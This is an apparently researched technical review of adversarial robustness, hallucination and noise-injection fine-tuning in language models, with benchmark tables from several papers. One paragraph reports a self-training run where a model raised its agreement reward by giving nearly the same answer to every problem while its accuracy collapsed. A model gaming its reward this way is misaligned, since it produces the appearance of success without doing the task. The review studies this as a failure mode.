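The proof works because the adversary makes conflicts between the features common. In a conflict, the strong feature points to one label and the weak features, taken together, point to the other. Without an adversary, conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so conflicts add at most 19 percentage points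 to its accuracy under attack. On the other 5% of attacked inputs, the strong and weak features all point to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by going against all the features, and it would lose 19 times as much ordinary accuracy as it gained under attack.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the adversary. Giving up four points of ordinary accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the trade-off comes from the task itself.

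### TRADES and its adjustable penalty

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a training method called TRADES that lets developers choose how much robustness to aim for. For an input *x* with label *y*, it minimises the average of

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × max *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

Here *f* is the model and *L* is a loss that grows as its two arguments differ. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty for changing the output, taken at the worst altered input *x*′ within a fixed distance of *x*. Zhang and colleagues write the weight *β* as 1/*λ*. They trained models with ten values of it, including these three:

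| Weight *β* | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, under attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, as the weight rose from 0.1 to 1, ordinary accuracy fell by about 0.24 points for each point of accuracy gained under attack. From 1 to 5, it fell by about 0.89 points for each point gained. On MNIST, an easier task, ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

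The correct label *y* appears only in the first term, so the penalty measures whether the output is stable, regardless of whether it is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label has zero penalty. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line, where the label alternates between narrow strips. A perfect classifier gets every ordinary input right, but an adversary can always push an input into a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. As *β* grows, the best solution moves from the perfect classifier towards the constant one.

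### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images do not resemble the tasks in these proofs. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. If the distance between classes is at least twice the largest change an attack can make, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented has no such gap, because the weak features of the two classes overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

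Yang and colleagues showed that a classifier can be both accurate and robust in principle, but they could not train one. Their adversarially trained model scored 83.51% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.81% for a model trained the standard way. They attributed the gap to the training methods, and found that adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, recovered some of the loss. On house-number photographs, dropout raised a TRADES model's ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

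A shortage of data can also produce the trade-off. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's error, because fitting local detail can distort the overall pattern the model learns. They also tested a remedy in which a model with standard training labels 500,000 unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on all of the data.

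| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

When both sides of the comparison used the same data, the loss in ordinary accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The extra data reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

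Later theory supports both sides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a robust and accurate classifier may exist without being learnable from data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a trade-off can persist even with unlimited data in a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. There, the best rule for ordinary inputs weights the features differently from the best rule under attack. If the features are independent and equally noisy, the two rules are the same and the trade-off disappears. Because the trade-off depends on the task, a theorem about one task does not settle whether it occurs in another.

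### What happens in language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how models cope with altered inputs, still calls the robustness-accuracy trade-off the most studied limit on methods for improving robustness. Results from recent experiments with language models are less uniform than that suggests.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to handle hostile prompts. An existing method, Self-RedTeam, often noticeably lowered scores for knowledge and instruction following. The paper's own method kept these scores close to those of the original models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank documents or score answers. Stronger adversarial training made these models more resistant to word swaps without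 necessarily making them less effective at their main task, but it did not reliably protect them against inserted text.

Randomly altering the instructions can reduce accuracy even less. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on instructions with deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a run in which they altered half of the instructions.

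| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Half of instructions altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, normal instructions | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| BBH, normal instructions | 66.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| BBH, all instructions altered | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 |

The altered training data made the model more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, with no visible drop in performance on normal instructions. But it did not make the model more robust than it was originally. On BBH, it only prevented a loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

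### Consistent answers and true answers

None of these experiments measured hallucination, which is a different problem from sensitivity to altered inputs. Yang and colleagues call a classifier *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer to every nearby input, and *astute* if it gives the right answer to all of them. If a language model names Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded, it is robust on that question but hallucinates every time.

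The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines robustness to include correctness as well as consistency, and treats hallucination as part of robustness. Under that definition, reducing hallucination improves robustness, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is about a narrower property.

Consistently wrong answers are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question once in the usual way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, other errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Methods that detect hallucination by looking for disagreement between answers also fail on these errors. When Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions,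 one such method had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing.

Consistency is still a useful signal when the model's most common answer is usually right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model without an answer key. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and earned a reward for each one that agreed with the majority. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems. In one run, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, so, like the constant classifier in the TRADES example, it was consistent without responding to the input.

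*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses why this happens. Rewarding agreement makes the model's initial majority answer more and more probable. Encouraging varied answers can keep the correct one among them, but encouraging all answers equally cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one, because that requires some information about which answer is true.

The consistency loss used by Khadangi and colleagues also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, because it compares two noisy runs of the model with each other. Their full training objective includes an ordinary loss on reference answers, which does measure this.

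### Random noise and worst-case changes

The theorem also assumes an adversary who picks the most damaging change to every feature. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each of the 10,000 weak features moves by 0.06 in a random direction, most of the movements cancel out. The features' average typically shifts by only 0.0006, far too little to push it past zero from its usual distance of 0.03. The classifier that relies on this average stays 99.9% accurate under random noise, whereas the adversary reduces its accuracy to 0.1%.

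Image experiments show the same difference. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains with random noise. It scored 94.64% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but only 0.15% under a worst-case attack, so it avoided the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training but gained almost no robustness. TRADES with a weight of 6 scored 84.92% on ordinary images and 56.61% under attack. Random changes can improve both measures when the attack is milder. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, and accuracy under the worst rotation or shift rose from 0.2% to 67.7%.

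Adding random noise to a language model's activations may still damage the model, especially if the noise is large, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

### What the theorem implies for hallucination

The theorem compares accuracy on ordinary inputs with accuracy on altered inputs for the same task. A false answer to an unaltered question is an error on an ordinary input, so fine-tuning that replaces such answers with correct ones raises ordinary accuracy and lowers *δ*. In the invented task, the highest possible accuracy under attack would then fall. The theorem does not cover code, algebra or instruction following, because these are separate tasks.

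The classifier in the theorem must also pick a label for every input, while a language model can say "I don't know". Declining more questions can cause the utility tax that Yona and colleagues describe, but that loss would occur even without an adversary.

The theorem could apply to one kind of anti-hallucination training, in which developers train a model to keep its answers correct under the worst possible rewording of a question or the worst disturbance of its activations. If the model answers normal questions by combining many weak cues, and the disturbance can reverse those cues, robust training will push it to stop using them. Its accuracy on normal questions will then fall, as it does in the invented task. The theorem does not require a loss if the model can instead rely on equally accurate evidence that survives the disturbance. Anyone who cites the theorem to explain a lower benchmark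 score after fine-tuning would need to show that the training was adversarial in this sense and that the model had depended on cues that the disturbance could reverse.

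## Adding noise during fine-tuning

Khadangi and colleagues used their method, NoiseFiT, to train models at several levels of random noise. They tested the models for hallucination and ran general benchmarks to measure performance on other tasks.

### How NoiseFiT works

Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B. They used the language model Grok 3 to generate the training data, which was 832 short questions with answers on subjects such as history, geography and science. They kept the questions easy to show that the method does not need complicated data. They trained low-rank adapters in every run.

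A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. NoiseFiT adds noise to the activations of some layers during training:

1. The program runs a batch of text through the model once without noise (the clean pass) and several times with noise.
2. For each layer, it calculates a signal-to-noise ratio, the average size of the clean activations divided by the average distance that the noise moved them.
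3. It selects a fixed number of layers with either the highest or the lowest ratios. Most runs used three layers, but some Mistral runs used six, twelve or all of them.
4. It adds noise to the selected layers and updates the adapters to reduce a loss.

In symbols, if *h* stands for a layer's activations, the ratio in step 2 is

ratio = mean |*h* clean| / mean |*h* noisy − *h* clean|

If the activations have an average size of 2 and the noise moves them by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 20. Khadangi and colleagues call layers with high ratios robust. They suspected that layers with low ratios needed more regularisation, and tried adding noise to each kind.

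The loss combines three terms:

loss = 0.5 × answer loss + 0.5 × soft loss + 0.1 × consistency loss

- The **answer loss** is the ordinary next-token loss on the reference answers, calculated on the clean pass.
- The **soft loss** is the KL divergence between the model's clean predictions and its noisy ones. A temperature setting can first make the clean predictions more or less confident.
- The **consistency loss** is the KL divergence between the predictions of two separate noisy passes.

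The answer loss is computed without noise, so the noise affects training only through the other two terms, which penalise predictions that change when the activations change. The plain fine-tune used only the answer loss, so it differs from NoiseFiT in both its loss and its use of noise.

A later anonymous supplement, *NoiseFiT* (2026), reports that when Llama-2-7B was trained on only one of the two noise terms, its scores on science questions (ARC), commonsense completion (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (MMLU) collapsed, while its TruthfulQA score was misleadingly high. With the consistency loss alone, nothing stops a model from behaving like the constant classifier in the TRADES example.

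### The noise level is not the dose

Khadangi and colleagues label each run with a base noise level of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3. The noise that reaches the activations can be much larger or smaller. For each activation *h*, the program draws a random number *ξ* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces *h* with *h* + *σξ*, where

*σ* = base level × *α* × gate × MAD × *w* × *η*

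The factors after the base level are as follows:

- *α* is a number that training can adjust.
- The gate is a setting between 0 and 1 that can reduce the noise or switch it off.
- MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how spread out the activations are. It is their median distance from their own median.
- *w* equals 1 for an activation at the median and shrinks towards zero for activations far from it, so unusually large activations receive little noise.
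- *η* measures the model's uncertainty. It equals *e* raised to the power of *H*, where *H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. If the model is certain of every token, *η* is 1. If it always divides its probability evenly among ten tokens, *η* is 10.

Multiplying the noise by the spread makes sense, because noise of a fixed size could swamp activations that vary by 0.01 and hardly affect ones that vary by 10. But a run with a tenth of the base level can still add more noise relative to the spread, because the uncertainty factor grows with the average entropy of the text. Suppose *α* and the gate are both 1 and the activation is at the median. At a base level of 0.1, on text with an average entropy of 0.5, the noise is 0.1 × *e*^0.5 = 0.16 times the spread. At a base level of 0.01, on text with an average entropy of 3, it is 0.01 × *e*³ = 0.20 times the spread.

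The factor *α* can also change the amount of noise during training. The consistency loss is zero when there is no noise, so training can reduce the loss simply by shrinking *α*. Khadangi and colleagues do not report the values *α* reached, so runs labelled 0.1 and 0.3 may have ended up with more similar amounts of noise than their labels suggest.

A better measure of the dose would be the realised relative disturbance, which is how far the noise moved the activations as a share of their typical size:

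disturbance = mean |*h* noisy − *h* clean| / mean |*h* clean|

The disturbance is one divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, so NoiseFiT already calculates it in step 2. A ratio of 20 means a disturbance of 5%. Researchers could compare this figure between layers, models and methods, which they cannot do with the base level.

Khadangi and colleagues plot the ratio for each layer, and a higher base level consistently gives a lower ratio. The pattern across layers differs between models. In Mistral and the two Llama models, the ratio rises with depth, so the layers with the highest ratios are near the output. In Gemma, the ratio falls with depth, so those layers are near the input, and noise added there passes through most of the network. The setting "three highest-ratio layers at 0.1" therefore adds noise to a different part of the network in Gemma than in the other models. Later layers may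 amplify or absorb the noise, so researchers would ideally also report how much it changed the model's final predictions.

### Why small noise makes a model smoother

*Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that adding a little noise to a network's inputs during training has nearly the same effect as penalising outputs that change sharply when the input changes.

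The argument is easiest to follow for a network *f* with one input *x*, a target *y* and squared error. Let *ε* be random noise with mean 0 and variance *σ*². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

*f*(*x* + *ε*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *ε* *f*′(*x*) + ½*ε*² *f*″(*x*)

and the average squared error over many draws of the noise is

(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + *σ*² *f*′(*x*)² + *σ*² (*f*(*x*) − *y*) *f*″(*x*)

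The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises steep slopes. The third depends on the curvature of *f* and can be negative, which would make it hard to minimise. Bishop showed that, for training purposes, the added terms reduce to a form that involves only slopes. Roughly, this is because a well-fitted network's errors average out to zero around each input, which makes the third term vanish.

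The same reasoning applies to NoiseFiT, although it adds noise inside the network and measures the change in predictions by KL divergence. Let *T* measure how strongly small changes in the activations alter the predicted probabilities. If the noise is small and the temperature is 1, the soft loss is about ½*σ*²*T*. The consistency loss is about *σ*²*T*, twice as large, because both passes it compares are noisy. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the two terms add about 0.35*σ*²*T* to the loss.

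This penalty grows with the variance of the noise, *σ*². If the actual noise were proportional to the base level, raising that level from 0.01 to 0.3 would increase the penalty 900-fold. A mild penalty could stop a model from memorising the exact wording of its 832 examples, but a very strong one would prevent it from responding differently to similar inputs, even when they need different answers. We might therefore expect small amounts of noise to do little harm, and the harm to increase rapidly at some higher level. The formula does not give that level, and it becomes inaccurate when the noise is large.

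Khadangi and colleagues offer a different theoretical reassurance, a bound on how much the noise can change the training loss:

|average loss with noise − loss without noise| ≤ *Cσ*²

Here *σ*² is the largest average squared size of the disturbance, and *C* is a constant that depends on the network. The paper interprets this as meaning that moderate noise does not drastically increase the loss. The bound does not directly apply to benchmark results. It compares one set of weights with and without noise, while a benchmark compares models with different weights after training, all run without noise. The bound also concerns the loss on simple factual questions, which may barely change while the model gets worse at mathematics. And because the paper gives no value for *C*, even a large increase in the loss could satisfy the bound.

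### Benchmark scores as the noise increases

Khadangi and colleagues trained only Mistral-7B at a base noise level of 0.3. The table shows the runs in which they added noise to the three layers with the lowest ratios.

| Benchmark | Plain fine-tune | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.34 | 45.47 | 45.84 | 44.53 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.29 | 25.16 | 28.07 | 30.54 |
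| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 30.01 | 29.95 | 29.97 | 29.53 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 38.84 | 39.48 | 39.89 | 39.51 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 11.46 | 13.68 | 13.49 | 10.91 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.97 | 3.35 | 3.01 | 2.75 |
| Mean of the six | 26.15 | 26.18 | 26.71 | 26.30 |

Scores did not decline steadily overall with more noise. BBH rose slightly and then fell back, while GPQA rose with each increase. The GPQA score at 0.01 is about what guessing would give on a four-option test, so that rise may not mean much. IFEval and MATH fell as the noise increased, but when the noise was in the three highest-ratio layers, going from 0.01 to 0.3 raised IFEval from 10.91 to 12.38 and MATH from 2.63 to 3.22.

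Adding noise to more layers also increases the total noise. At a base level of 0.1, BBH scored 45.84 with noise in three low-ratio layers, 44.53 with six, 43.59 with twelve and 44.81 with all layers. IFEval fell from 13.49 with three layers to 11.65 with twelve or all layers, still slightly above the plain fine-tune. With noise in every layer, the MMLU-Pro score was 29.00, the lowest of any Mistral run but only one point below the plain fine-tune.

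Khadangi and colleagues give no hallucination scores for the runs at 0.3 or with six layers, so we can't tell whether the strongest noise reduced hallucination at all. If it didn't, we can learn little about a trade-off from the model keeping its benchmark scores.

### Hallucination and benchmark scores compared

The hallucination test used 208 questions similar to the training data. Each model answered every question five times, and Grok 3 judged the answers against the correct ones. The score is the average share judged correct, so higher is better.

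Khadangi and colleagues report these results separately from the benchmarks. The table below combines them, comparing each model's plain fine-tune with the NoiseFiT run that scored best on the hallucination test. All five selected runs used three layers.

| Model | Base level and layers | Hallucination test | IFEval | MATH | Change in mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1, highest-ratio | 28.8 → 36.6 | 15.16 → 12.20 | 0.70 → 0.68 | −0.3 |
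| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, highest-ratio | 54.0 → 55.8 | 8.69 → 7.95 | 0.07 → 0.17 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.1, highest-ratio | 47.6 → 54.6 | 37.52 → 29.21 | 4.74 → 2.15 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01, highest-ratio | 66.4 → 70.2 | 9.98 → 9.80 | 1.31 → 1.52 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1, lowest-ratio | 77.2 → 78.4 | 11.46 → 13.49 | 2.97 → 3.01 | +0.6 |

Of Gemma's five fine-tuned versions, the one that scored highest on the hallucination test scored lowest on IFEval, MATH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. It had noise in the three highest-ratio layers at a base level of 0.1. Another version, with noise in the same layers at a base level of 0.01, avoided most of that loss. It scored 53.2 on the hallucination test, 39.37 on IFEval and 5.08 on MATH, all better than the plain fine-tune. The higher level added only 1.4 points on the hallucination test, about three of the 208 questions, and lowered the IFEval score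 by 10.2 points.

The choice of layers mattered even more for Gemma's hallucination score. At the same base noise level of 0.01, adding noise to the three lowest-ratio layers gave a score of 43.8. This was worse than the plain fine-tune's score and 9.4 points below the score with noise in the highest-ratio layers.

Two things may explain why Gemma lost so much on IFEval. It was the only one of the five models that had already been instruction-tuned, and it had much more to lose, since its plain fine-tune scored 37.5 on the benchmark while the others scored between 9 and 15. Its highest-ratio layers are also near the input, where noise can disturb all the later layers. Khadangi and colleagues did not test either explanation.

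Mistral's best run shows no such loss, but its gain on the hallucination test was only 1.2 points, or two to three questions. Ten of the thirteen noisy Mistral runs with a hallucination score did worse than the plain fine-tune, so picking the best one probably exaggerates the benefit. Of the five models, Qwen and Gemma had both the largest gains on the hallucination test and the largest losses on IFEval. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but with only five models it could easily be a coincidence.

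IFEval scores also went in opposite directions in small and large models. On the four smaller models, 13 of the 16 noisy runs scored below the plain fine-tune, while on Mistral 17 of the 20 scored above it. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because every run on a given model is compared with the same plain fine-tune, and one unusually high or low score for that fine-tune would shift all of the model's comparisons together.

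Some of the gains from noise may come from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does. The original Gemma scored 50.6 on the hallucination test, and plain fine-tuning lowered that score. The best NoiseFiT run therefore beat plain fine-tuning by 7.0 points but the original model by only 4.0. On questions about when historical events happened, Gemma scored 76.6 before fine-tuning, 41.7 after plain fine-tuning and 76.6 in its best NoiseFiT run. On questions about who invented something, the scores were 65.2, 45.3 and 63.2. Mistral's overall score rose with plain fine-tuning, but its score on questions about animals fell from 63.5 to 34.1, and its best NoiseFiT run raised that only to 38.8.

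### Noise in the embeddings

An older method, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *NEFTune*, adds noise at the model's input. A model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. During fine-tuning, NEFTune adds a random number to every entry of these vectors. It draws the numbers evenly from the range between −1 and 1 and multiplies them by

*α* / √(*Ld*)

where *L* is the number of tokens in the text, *d* is the number of entries per embedding, and *α* is the nominal noise level (not the learnable factor in NoiseFiT). The noise over the whole text then has a length of about *α*/√3, or 2.9 for *α* = 5, however long the text is. The noise on each token does depend on the length of the text. With the same *α*, a token in a 50-token example receives twice as much noise as one in a 200-token example.

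Jain and colleagues also tested whether the noise changed the words, by adding it to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and finding the real token nearest to each result. Up to *α* = 15, the highest level in their training runs, the nearest token was always the original one. Some tokens began to change at *α* = 25. This test is a better measure of the noise's actual effect than *α* is, because it shows that every word was still recognisable to the model at the levels used in training.

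They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three sets of instructions and measured chat quality with AlpacaEval, using ChatGPT as the judge.

| Training data | No noise | *α* = 5 | *α* = 10 | *α* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.26 | 62.55 | 61.18 | 61.86 |
| Evol-Instruct | 62.55 | 67.58 | 65.59 | 66.58 |
| OpenPlatypus | 57.20 | 60.99 | 60.62 | 61.74 |

The lowest noise level produced nearly all of the improvement, and tripling the noise changed the scores by no more than two points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement on Alpaca was even larger, from 29.79 to 64.69. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed about the same, so the noise did not visibly affect knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness.

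The noise seems to have worked as a regulariser, as Bishop's analysis would suggest. It raised the model's loss on the Alpaca training data and slightly lowered its loss on Evol-Instruct, a dataset the model had not trained on. The model also copied less of the exact wording of its training answers.

The gains were much smaller when Jain and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on a compressed version of the model. On Alpaca, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 26.71 to 31.43 at *α* = 5, but only to 29.01 at *α* = 15. NoiseFiT also trains low-rank adapters, which might be one reason its noise changed so little in most models.

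NEFTune could still increase the number of false statements. It lengthened the average answer after training on Alpaca from 375 to 1,062 characters. If the share of false claims stayed the same, the longer answers would contain almost three times as many. Jain and colleagues did not check the claims in these answers, but they did show that length alone does not explain the higher chat scores. When they forced an ordinary fine-tune of LLaMA-1 to write answers of about 1,100 characters, its score rose only from 32.36 to 38.58, while the NEFTune model scored 61.99.

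### Scrambled instructions and wrong answers

Researchers can also add noise to the training text itself. In their main experiment, described earlier, Alajrami and colleagues varied the share of instructions they altered. In a second experiment, they altered every instruction and varied the share of its words they shuffled, from 25% to 100%. With a quarter of its words shuffled, "Summarize the following paragraph" might become "following the Summarize paragraph". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples and tested every model with normal instructions.

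| Words shuffled | BBH | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (true and informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| 25% | 61.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| 75% | 62.4 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Even complete shuffling did not lower scores on these tests. The paper gives uncertainties of about one point for BBH and two for GSM8K, so many of the differences between rows could be chance. The truthfulness score fell by 1.7 points when half of the words were shuffled but ended 1.1 points above its starting value, so testing only the first three levels might have suggested a steady decline.

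This is less surprising given that Alajrami and colleagues scrambled only the instruction. They left the input text (such as the paragraph to summarise) and the correct response unchanged, and they suggest that the model could work out the task from the input.

Corrupting the correct response does far more harm than corrupting the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two kinds of noise in several models. In one experiment, a small Qwen2 model learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives its accuracy after training on data in which some reviews contained typing errors or had the wrong label.

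| Training examples altered | Typing errors in the review | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41 | 94.41 |
| 20% | 94.21 | 90.71 |
| 30% | 94.02 | 81.62 |
| 40% | 94.21 | 57.72 |

With wrong labels, the damage grew at an increasing rate until the model was close to guessing. Typing errors had almost no effect at any level, although each affected review had errors in only about 10% of its words. NoiseFiT, NEFTune and instruction scrambling all leave the reference answers intact, which helps explain why they do so little harm. A percentage or noise level alone is therefore a poor guide to how damaging the training will be.

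### The shape of the relation

The table shows NoiseFiT's average benchmark change from the plain fine-tune at each base noise level, to check whether the losses grow with the noise. It includes only runs that added noise to three layers. For the four models other than Gemma, the averages combine runs on the highest-ratio and lowest-ratio layers. Gemma is listed separately, with the highest-ratio layers only, because it had no run on the lowest-ratio layers at a base level of 0.1.

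| Models | Base level | Hallucination test | IFEval | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other models (8 runs per level) | 0.01 | +1.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| | 0.1 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B (1 run per level) | 0.01 | +5.6 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| | 0.1 | +7.0 | −8.3 | −2.4 |

With ten times the nominal noise, the four other models hallucinated less and followed instructions less well. Both changes fit a trade-off, but they are tiny. The extra loss on IFEval is about 0.3 points, or fewer than two of its roughly 500 prompts, and the mean of the six benchmarks did not change.

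For most models, benchmark scores fit a flat line over the range of noise that Khadangi and colleagues tested, so the data do not support a simple rule that each increase in noise lowers scores by a set number of points. Scores also stay roughly flat as noise increases with NEFTune and instruction scrambling.

Gemma's results fit a different curve, with no loss at low noise and a sharp drop somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. A smoothness penalty that grows with the square of the noise could produce this curve. But the drop comes from a single training run, and single runs can be misleading even when noise does obvious damage. In the study of wrong labels, Llama-2-7B scored 85.7 on reading comprehension after training on clean data, 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. The wrong answers clearly did damage, but raising their share from 30% to 40% should not improve the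 score.

Noise strong enough to drown out a model's activations would break almost any model, so benchmark scores cannot stay flat at every noise level. Finding where they start to fall would require repeated fine-tuning runs that add noise to the same layers, increasing it until scores clearly collapse, and measuring at each level how much the noise actually disturbed the activations and how often the model hallucinated. NoiseFiT's published results for the highest noise level include benchmark scores for only one model and no hallucination scores.

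## Supervised fine-tuning and forgotten facts

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even if every training answer is correct. One explanation for losses like Gemma's in the NoiseFiT experiments is that training a model on new facts interferes with its recall of facts it learned earlier. If so, a method that prevents forgetting could both reduce hallucination and protect other abilities.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

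Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this explanation on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They first measured how well the model knew each fact. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was

- *highly known* if the most probable answer was right with every prompt,
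- *maybe known* if it was right with some prompts,
- *weakly known* if it was never right but some of the random samples were,
- *unknown* if all 170 answers were wrong.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and then fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

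accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points, and learning the unknown half subtracts about 4.2.

The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after long training. Accuracy also fell on types of question not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

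Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". After long training on a set in which half the examples were unknown, this lowered wrong answers from 61.2% to 21.2% of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 38.8% to 34.4%.

Training only on the best-known facts also led to lower accuracy on maybe-known test facts, at 60.1% compared with 69.9% after training on maybe-known facts.

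### Known, unknown and held-out facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats this experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training set has 8,000 highly known facts, which teach the model the question format, and 8,000 unknown facts, which measure how much new information it learns. A third set of known facts, held out of training, measures forgetting.

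In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the format, and its accuracy on held-out facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the experimenters removed the unknown facts from the training set, held-out accuracy stayed stable.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
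|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Their held-out accuracy ended at about 85% with ordinary training and about 95% with self-distillation.

Facts known less securely were more easily lost. In the 1.5B model, ordinary training lowered accuracy on maybe-known facts from about 64% to 43%. Removing the unknown facts from the training data prevented most of this loss, but it lowered accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%, compared with about 14% after ordinary training.

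### How self-distillation works

Self-distillation limits how far the model's predictions can move while it learns. The experimenters trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continued training on known and unknown facts together. The loss is

*L* = *L*task + *λ* × *L*distil

*L*distil = *τ*² × mean KL(teacher's predictions at *τ* ‖ student's predictions at *τ*)

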